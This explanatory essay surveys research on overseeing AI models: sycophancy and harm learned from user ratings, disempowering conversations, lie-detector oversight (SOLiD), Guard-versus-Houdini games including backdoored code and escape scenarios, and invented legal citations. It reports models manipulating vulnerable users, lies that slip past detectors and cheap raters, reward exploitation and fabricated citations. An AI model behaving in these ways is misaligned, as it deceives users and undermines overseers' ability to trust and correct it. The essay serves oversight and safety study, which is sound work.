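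Paid raters offer some protection here because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one rater's weaknesses. A user, by contrast, may have told the model about her loneliness, politics or debts.

The study's main limitation is that its users were simulated. The researchers told them what to reward, and describe one of the four settings, in which people enjoyed the results of harmful choices, as unrealistic. A simulated user can also rate every conversation, whereas Meta's users left a heart on only one message in a thousand. When real feedback is this sparse and noisy, a small group of users might be much harder to identify through training.

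Other objections are weaker. The background descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the effect also appeared without that clue. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. The study therefore gives good evidence that training can teach a model to single out a minority of users if their feedback rewards harm clearly enough. It can't show how many such users there are, or how strongly their real ratings would influence a model.

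### What real users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include Claude confirming a user's conspiracy theory, declaring that someone's partner is "toxic", or writing an emotional message for the user to send word for word.

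The researchers had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and distorted actions in one in 6,000. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, they examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

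Ratings were below average when the conversation contained signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted someone else's judgement. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Regret can correct the reward only if users realise that something went wrong, and people with false beliefs usually don't.

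These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. However, the researchers found consistent patterns across topics, so higher ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones can't fully explain the result.

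Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would push Claude towards disempowering answers. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose among them. The share of disempowering answers among those chosen changed little when the preference model had more to choose from.

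That is mildly reassuring, since the raw ratings gave some reason to expect an increase. But it also means the preference model did little to discourage these answers. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

### How to admit a user signal

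A developer that wants to use reactions as rewards can take five precautions.

1. **Compare the signal with gold labels, separately for each type of error.** For dosing questions, pharmacists would check a sample of conversations, including ones that nobody rated. The developer would then calculate the average reward for correct answers, obvious errors and persuasive errors, as in the invented example above. A good overall correlation is not enough, because it may come entirely from errors that users can see. If persuasive errors earn as much as correct answers, the signal shouldn't reward accuracy, though it may still be useful for tone. The developer should also check whether the reward depends on the topic or on how close the conversation is to its end.

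2. **Look at what happened later.** A programmer may undo an edit a week after accepting it, and a pharmacist may correct a dose the same evening. If these cases had good ratings at first, the developer has found a kind of error that the signal misses. Later outcomes have problems of their own, because many other things affect them. Han and colleagues caution that long-term measures, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict from individual answers. They are therefore often better for checking a signal than for replacing it.

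3. **Limit the signal's weight.** In Meta's experiment, a weight of 0.1 cost much less helpfulness than a weight of 0.3. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. Nie and colleagues decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward at all, and only let them help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. They also watch for signs that a model is exploiting its reward. In one failed version, a reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones, while active users used the chatbot 2.9% less. The team now aims for about 60% and treats 65% as the limit. A low weight helps only if another signal penalises the error, so it would not stop a persuasive mistake that the raters also miss.

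4. **Test for sycophancy before release.** One test is to ask the same factual question several times, with the user suggesting the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing. The developer should also inspect highly rated conversations like those used in training, with separate results for users who seem vulnerable, because public tests missed the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. A judge that played no part in training should mark the answers. A bad result has to be able to stop the release even when users like the new model, and so do the doubts of experienced testers.

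5. **Keep a way back.** The developer should save the previous weights, release the new version to a small group first and decide in advance what would trigger a reversal. A change to the system prompt can reduce the harm while the reversal is under way, as it did for GPT-4o. Frequent releases need extra care. With a new version every five hours, a fault that takes a week to appear may have passed through more than thirty versions, so the developer needs a record of which reactions trained each one. It also has to correct the reward before training again, or the next version may learn the same behaviour.

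## What changes as models become more capable

A check that works on one model may not work on a more capable one. Errors become rarer, the remaining ones become harder to see, and people use the model so much more that they can examine only a small share of its output.

An invented example shows how these three trends combine. Users ask an early model 1,000 questions, get 200 wrong answers and catch half of them. A few years later, users ask a better model 20,000 questions. Only 2% of its answers are wrong, but users catch a tenth of those 400 errors, so the number of uncaught errors rises from 100 to 360.

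| | Early model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 (20%) | 400 (2%) |
| Errors that users catch | 100 (50%) | 40 (10%) |
| Errors that users miss | 100 | 360 |
| Share of all answers that users rescue | 10% | 0.2% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught | 10% | 1.8% |

Each answer is much less likely to be wrong than before, yet the number of uncaught errors has risen 3.6-fold. The extra questions multiply it by 20, the lower error rate divides it by 10, and the rise in the share of errors missed, from 50% to 90%, multiplies it by 1.8. If users had still asked only 1,000 questions, they would have missed only 18 errors. Checking has also become far less productive, because users now catch an error in one answer in 500 instead of one in ten.

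### Rare errors

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people catch an AI's errors at different levels of accuracy. Participants judged whether a cloudy image contained a perfect T among similar L-like shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed T, but sometimes it boxed an L when there was no T or left a real T unmarked. The researchers controlled the images so that errors were no harder to see when the AI was more accurate. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of errors being rarer.

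| Accuracy of the simulated AI | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marks that participants rejected | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Unmarked Ts that participants found | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 91% | 93% | 96% |

When the AI was 90% accurate, people caught fewer errors but made better decisions overall. These figures are rough, since each participant at 90% saw only four errors of each kind. Follow-up experiments with less experienced participants gave mixed results, and in some, people rejected more false marks when the AI was more accurate. None of the experiments found a drop as steep as the one from 50% to 10% in the invented example. But none tested an AI that was more than 95% accurate, and the participants had little at stake.

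There are good reasons to expect some decline. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants also missed more targets when targets were rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Checking also becomes a worse use of a worker's time. Suppose a share *p* of answers is wrong, a check catches a share *q* of the errors, and each check costs the worker effort worth *c*. If her employer pays a bonus *B* for every correct final answer, checking raises her chance of the bonus by *pq*. It is worth her while only if

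*B* > *c* / (*pq*)

In the example, the bonus has to be more than 10 times the cost of a check with the early model, and more than 500 times with the better one. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear. Gérard Cachon, the economist whose work with Bastani inspired the proof, explains in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that workers put in less effort because they reasonably expect a careful review to find nothing.

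A nurse has better reasons to check a dose than a bonus. Her hospital could also keep *p* high by planting errors in practice drills and rewarding her for finding them.

People's beliefs about the model matter too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers who misjudge an AI's ability adjust their effort, and whether the team then benefits when the AI improves. Matzen and colleagues found that, among participants whose simulated AI was right only half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The cause could run in either direction, because people who miss an AI's errors will naturally overestimate it.

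### Errors that are harder to see

As models become more capable, their remaining errors may also become more convincing. The checker described earlier, which rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The comparison covered problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so a difference in the problems can't explain the lower rejection rate.

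The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes. The stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Checkers were about as good at accepting correct solutions from both, so they were less accurate on the stronger models almost entirely because they missed more errors.

People also struggle with difficult cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A developer who sends low-confidence cases to people is therefore relying on their judgement where they find it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

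### More output than people can read

The clearest evidence on volume comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company through 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company nearly met that goal in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

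The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. However, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and so did later fixes.

The flat rates are reassuring, though some bugs may not have been found yet. Because the number of changes doubled, a constant rate of reversals also means about twice as many reversals. He and his colleagues caution that other companies may see smaller gains in output, because this one was unusually well placed to benefit, with no limits on its engineers' use of commercial AI coding tools.

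### How much a judgement is worth

A developer can spend far more on a judgement that trains the model than a user can spend checking one answer. If a model gives a billion answers, checking each for one minute would take about 10,000 people a year of full-time work. For $1 million, the developer could instead buy 1,000 expert judgements at $1,000 each. That would cost a tenth of a cent per answer, but it would help only if those judgements improved the answers no expert saw.

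In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats oversight as mainly a problem of cost. People might be able to judge any one of a model's actions if they investigated it for long enough, but the model may take too many actions for that. The developer then has to set a budget for each action, and a better method of oversight gives better judgements for the same cost, or equally good ones for less. Shlegeris thinks this case is more important than the one that discussions of scalable oversight often imagine, in which no human could ever understand the model's actions.

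Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from earlier models that are not far beyond human ability. A developer would probably have the resources to understand any single action by such a model, but not all of them. With later models, this distinction disappears if investigating one action would take more resources than the whole project.

The right budget also depends on how many judgements training requires. If larger models learn more from each example, a developer might do best to buy far fewer judgements and spend much more on each. Shlegeris calls for research on this trade-off. But extra time doesn't guarantee a better judgement. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* did no better than GPT-4 even after their research.

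Shlegeris also distinguishes how many judgements a budget can buy from how long each one takes. A day's delay in getting a label makes some kinds of training less effective, but the same delay makes a dosing check useless to the nurse, so she can't copy the developer's strategy of making fewer, slower and better judgements.

### Sending suspected lies to better raters

A developer can also save money by reserving its best raters for suspicious answers. Cundy and Gleave proposed a way to do this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They call it SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, and it has four steps:

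1. Reliable raters label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. A simple classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from the numbers in the model's middle layer at the end of each answer.
3. The classifier then scores the answers that the developer wants to use for training. Those above a threshold go to an expensive, reliable rater, and the rest go to a cheap rater whom a plausible lie may fool.
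4. The developer uses the raters' preferences for ordinary RLHF.

In June 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a test of SOLiD on much larger models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. In one of the paper's conversations, the assistant's instructions mention that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. She asks how the protest plans are going, and a deceptive answer leaves out the leak.

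The raters were simulated. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a detected lie about 12% of the time. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights showed a similar trend when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

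This is encouraging, but 14% is still about one answer in seven. Cundy and Gleave point out that SOLiD doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the most rewarding answer is still a lie that the detector misses and the cheap rater likes. Much of the improvement with size came from larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning began. Their reward models were no better at favouring the truth, and at lower detection rates they were even better at reproducing the cheap rater's preference for undetected lies.

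A cheaper version of SOLiD penalises every flagged answer instead of paying an expert to review it. It did about as well as the original, with 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Hollinsworth and colleagues report how often the detector flagged honest answers when they set it to catch 90% of lies:

| What the detector learned from | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
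|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, a dataset that puts models under pressure to lie | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | Not reported |

Changing the source of the answers also caused false alarms. At the strictest settings, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the honest answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself.

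These false alarms matter more when lies are rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 answers are lies. With the Qwen detector trained on similar conversations, experts would review about 3,700 answers, roughly half of them honest. With a false alarm rate of 43%, they would review about 44,000, nearly all of them honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to invest in varied, representative data for the detector before anything else.

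The experiment was also simpler than real training. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and a reader could always identify the lie from the conversation. The researchers did few runs at the largest model size and tested no reasoning models. SOLiD may also be little help with the antibiotic dose. An assistant that has learned the wrong dose isn't lying, so there is no particular reason to expect a lie detector to flag its answer.

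### The gap between overseer and model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful feature in a program and the Guard inspects it.
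- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.
- In Mafia, a group of Guards looks for the Houdini among them.
- In Wargames, the Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story.

Each model received one rating as a Guard, *G*, and another as a Houdini, *H*. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

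The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and a 9% chance when Houdini is 400 points ahead. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo score. They assume that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model can play it, then rises in a straight line and finally levels off.

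The effect of general ability differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdinis more than Guards. Stronger Houdinis more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though they didn't hide it any better.

Oversight can also work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. Overseeing a model that is 400 points more capable succeeds 50% of the time in one stage. If the gap is split into two 200-point stages, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. But if the Guard has no initial advantage, the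 chance of success falls from 9% with one stage to 6% with two.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in each game, given a total gap of 400 points and the best number of stages. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These percentages are weak evidence about current models. The experiments took place in early 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general scores spanned only 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The calculation also treats the stages as independent and assumes that skill never levels off. Nobody trained a model on the Guards' verdicts, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. The differences between the games are more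 informative, because they suggest that a developer may be able to choose forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the model being overseen.

### Do training signals scale better than user safeguards?

Training spreads mistaken judgements as widely as correct ones, so a training signal scales well only if the judgements stay accurate and the good behaviour carries over to cases that nobody judged. The common view that training signals scale and user safeguards don't is right about cost, but otherwise depends on these two conditions.

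Accuracy is easiest to maintain when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply them to check the result. Many tasks have no such easy check. Zhou and colleagues found that their checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. A checker that got the wrong answer might reject a correct solution. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of wrongly rejected solutions involved this mistake.

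More capable checkers were generally better, but not in every case. On hard mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little more useful than a checker with 7 billion weights. Today's models would do much better on those problems, but developers now need to check harder work by stronger models.

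Whether good behaviour carries over is less predictable. A model that learns to lower the dose of one antibiotic for patients with failing kidneys should ideally do the same for other drugs that the kidneys clear. But the SOLiD detector failed badly on unfamiliar data, and a reward model could fail in the same way because its judgement is also learned. The best method from Anthropic's automated researchers carried over much better to mathematics than to coding. As people use models for more kinds of work, a larger share of answers will differ from anything a rater has judged.

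A user safeguard that is itself a capable model can improve as models do, unlike a fixed warning. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. In February 2026, a reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.6 identified the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, one based on Claude Opus 5 did so 71.9% of the time.

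Prompts that encouraged the reviewer to explore more raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost only about 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Shlegeris's point about quality per unit of cost therefore also applies to user safeguards.

Suppose a similar aid flags 72% of the 400 errors in the invented example, along with 5% of the correct answers. Users then have 1,268 flagged answers to examine instead of 20,000. If they recognise 80% of the real errors among them, they catch about 230 and miss about 170, compared with the 360 they missed without the aid.

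The rate may be lower than 72% in other uses. Results fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The test measured how many known bugs the reviewers found, not how many false alarms they raised. Its code goes back to 2015, so people wrote much of it. If the findings of Zhou and colleagues also apply to code, bugs written by a strong model will be harder to find.

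Users of such an aid also have to trust it. In the example, they no longer look at the 18,732 unflagged answers, which include 112 errors. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading code comment or description of the change, so both the aid and the user can miss a persuasive mistake. They also cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

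Finding out how far to trust an aid is easier than checking every answer it gives. A hospital's acceptance test can measure how often the aid misses errors, and nurses can use that result without understanding every verdict. The test should report results separately for different kinds of case. For example, the AI reviewers missed more bugs in large code changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file, so a team could have people read those changes more carefully. Yang and colleagues recommend that software teams build a test from bugs in their own code and keep monitoring the reviewer as models change.

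## Where to correct an error, worked through on invented court citations

A lawyer asks an AI model for precedents, the model supplies a case that no court ever decided, and the lawyer files a brief that cites it. A developer can train the model to invent fewer cases, and the lawyer can look up each case before filing.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it contained 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The other 939 were from earlier years, so more than 200 of the decisions added since December were older ones. The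 database relies partly on tips, includes a few cases where nobody has confirmed the use of AI, and can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

The 50 newest entries in early May 2026 cover 15 days. People representing themselves were responsible for 28 of them and lawyers for 18. The rest include an arbitrator and, in one unclear case from Georgia, both a prosecutor and a judge.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often models invent cases. The study gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous, so they take longer to check.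 The study does not cover the models of 2026.

### One brief and the people who could have stopped it

In June 2025, the defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, filed a motion to dismiss that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

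Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain. His reply blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" and contained another false citation, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*. A few days before the August hearing, he submitted another brief with an invented case. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

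| When | Who could have caught the error | What it would have taken | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone used the model | The developer | Training the model to admit that it knows no suitable case | The model invented cases |
| Before filing | The AI reviewers | Looking up each case in a legal database | Three rounds of review left 14 invented cases in the brief |
| Before filing | The lawyer | Opening each case | He didn't |
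| After filing | Other lawyers and the court | Looking up the cases | They found the errors, but the client still lost |

The lawyer could easily have checked the citations. In another New York case, *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the judge wrote that a manual check "would have instantly shown" that each citation was fake or inaccurate (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026).

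Adding reviewers doesn't help if each assumes someone else has looked up the cases. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a court imposed $60,000 in sanctions on a law firm and one of its partners. The partner had used ChatGPT and knew other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer said reading the cited cases wasn't part of his final review. The firm's policy required lawyers to check AI output meticulously.

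In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft, but the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Unless a developer trains on rulings like these, the same model can invent a case for the next lawyer.

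### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation of why models invent facts instead of admitting that they don't know. It traces the problem to two stages of development.

During pretraining, a model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This account fits references less well, because publications are usually mentioned in many places. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than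 a database does.

Later training could correct much of this, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. Under this grading, a model that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

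Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns zero. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, its average score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence, a guess now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better.

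| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The proposal is about tests, but developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by test scores, so a grading rule can indirectly affect a model's weights. Developers can also use the rule directly as a reward in training.

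Kalai and colleagues showed how grading can discourage a useful fix. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the fix raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by never answering.

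### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model can only generate text, and that incentives change the style of that text but not the need to produce it. This is true, but "I found no case on this point" is also text. If training makes that sentence more likely when the model has no real case to cite, the lawyer benefits, whether or not the model can be said to know anything.

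Kalai and colleagues themselves raise a more practical objection, that users rarely state a threshold. One threshold also doesn't suit every use. A lawyer collecting ideas may welcome a doubtful lead that would be dangerous in a finished brief. If a false citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary search for a case the model had right, the threshold should be 10/11, or about 91%. Demir knows of no measured value for this ratio in legal research.

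It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from rewards. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because a third of the questions had no correct citation.

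Naboulsi then trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether they were real. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations. A careless grader could therefore reward fabrication. But the study did not find the extra rise it had predicted where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and models may invent citations simply because they have learned to follow instructions. To settle this, someone would have to change the reward during training and compare the results.

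### What happened when developers trained on the penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the penalty as a reward and varied the threshold from question to question. The first attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated, and too often even when errors carried no penalty.

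Training worked better when the model stated its confidence *p* with each answer. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its reward. After a small model was trained this way on mathematics, its stated confidence on factual questions was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although the small model answered far fewer correctly.

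*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) explained why the first attempt had failed. For each group of answers to the same question, the training method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, which measures their spread. Suppose half of the answers are right and half are wrong. At *t* = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at *t* = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After both steps, each pair becomes 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

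He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where huge penalties would otherwise have made training unstable. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the new model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. So a single model can learn to respond to different thresholds, though 81% is still below the 90% the user asked for.

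The results were much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall and probably the closest of the eight tests to remembering court cases. The accuracy of the model's answers fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. The model abstained more usefully than before, but would still have scored better by never answering. Neither study tested legal citations.

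For invented citations, letting the model search may matter more than the training reward. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no statute citations or almost none. Some small models that rarely or never used the tool invented about a fifth of their citations. Training still matters because it affects whether the model uses the tool.

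Looking up a Thai statute is easier than finding an American precedent that supports an argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17–33% of answers from legal research tools with built-in retrieval. A tool can retrieve a real case and still misdescribe it.

### Helping the lawyer catch it

A link to each cited case is the simplest user safeguard, because an invented case has no page to open. But a link only helps if people click it. In the trial by Kim and colleagues described earlier, sources reduced over-reliance, but most participants never opened one. Access to a legal database isn't enough either. Charlotin lists a LexisNexis or CoCounsel product as the AI tool in three of the 50 entries from spring 2026.

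Citation checkers look up citations for the user. Liu and colleagues tested them on 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs, with errors planted in many of them. The best checker, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten warnings were false alarms. That share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer.

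The agent reliably spotted cases that didn't exist. It had more trouble with subtler errors, and found only 52.8% of wrong page references. It sometimes failed because it couldn't access commercial databases, which many people who represent themselves in court can't access either.

A checker also needs to recognise when none of the available cases is right. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and several summaries of what a cited case had decided. When the correct summary was missing, six inexpensive language models picked a wrong one 38–86% of the time. The most cautious of four models built to choose between fixed options did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the correct summaries. Accepting the best language model's choice only when one of these other models agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more citations to a person.

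Courts are also adding rules. According to Demir, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and its State Bar has proposed making lawyers verify that their citations exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations aren't fabricated.

There is little evidence that such rules work. Lawyers already had a duty to read the cases they cite, and the judge in *Flycatcher* relied on that duty. Another court had already sanctioned the Illinois partner over at least 12 invalid citations. The number of known incidents has kept rising, but more people are using AI and more courts are looking for errors, so the rules may still have prevented some. A rule probably has the best chance of working if it makes someone open each cited case rather than sign another statement.

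### Four criteria for choosing

Training is most valuable for errors that many users meet, because one correction reaches all of them, including those who never check. But even after a large average improvement, a single brief can still be at risk of containing an invented citation. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 60 citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁶⁰, where *r* is the share of citations the model invents.

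| Share of citations invented | Average number in 60 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 3.9 | 98% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 0.7 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% |

That chance would fall below 1% only if the model invented no more than about one citation in 6,000. Invented citations probably cluster in difficult briefs, so the true chances may be lower, but a lawyer still can't safely skip the check. She may also find it harder to stay alert as errors become rarer.

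Where to correct an error depends partly on whether the user knows something that no rater knows. Anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case exists, so a developer can build that check into training. But whether the case helps a particular client may depend on facts that only the client's lawyer knows, just as only the nurse may know that the patient's dialysis stopped last night. The lawyer also knows whether she is brainstorming or about to file.

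A user can look up a citation in minutes, before filing the brief. Even Cursor's five-hour training cycle is too slow for a brief due this afternoon. A developer can sometimes act faster without training, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions and then restored the old version, but that doesn't correct an answer someone has already used.

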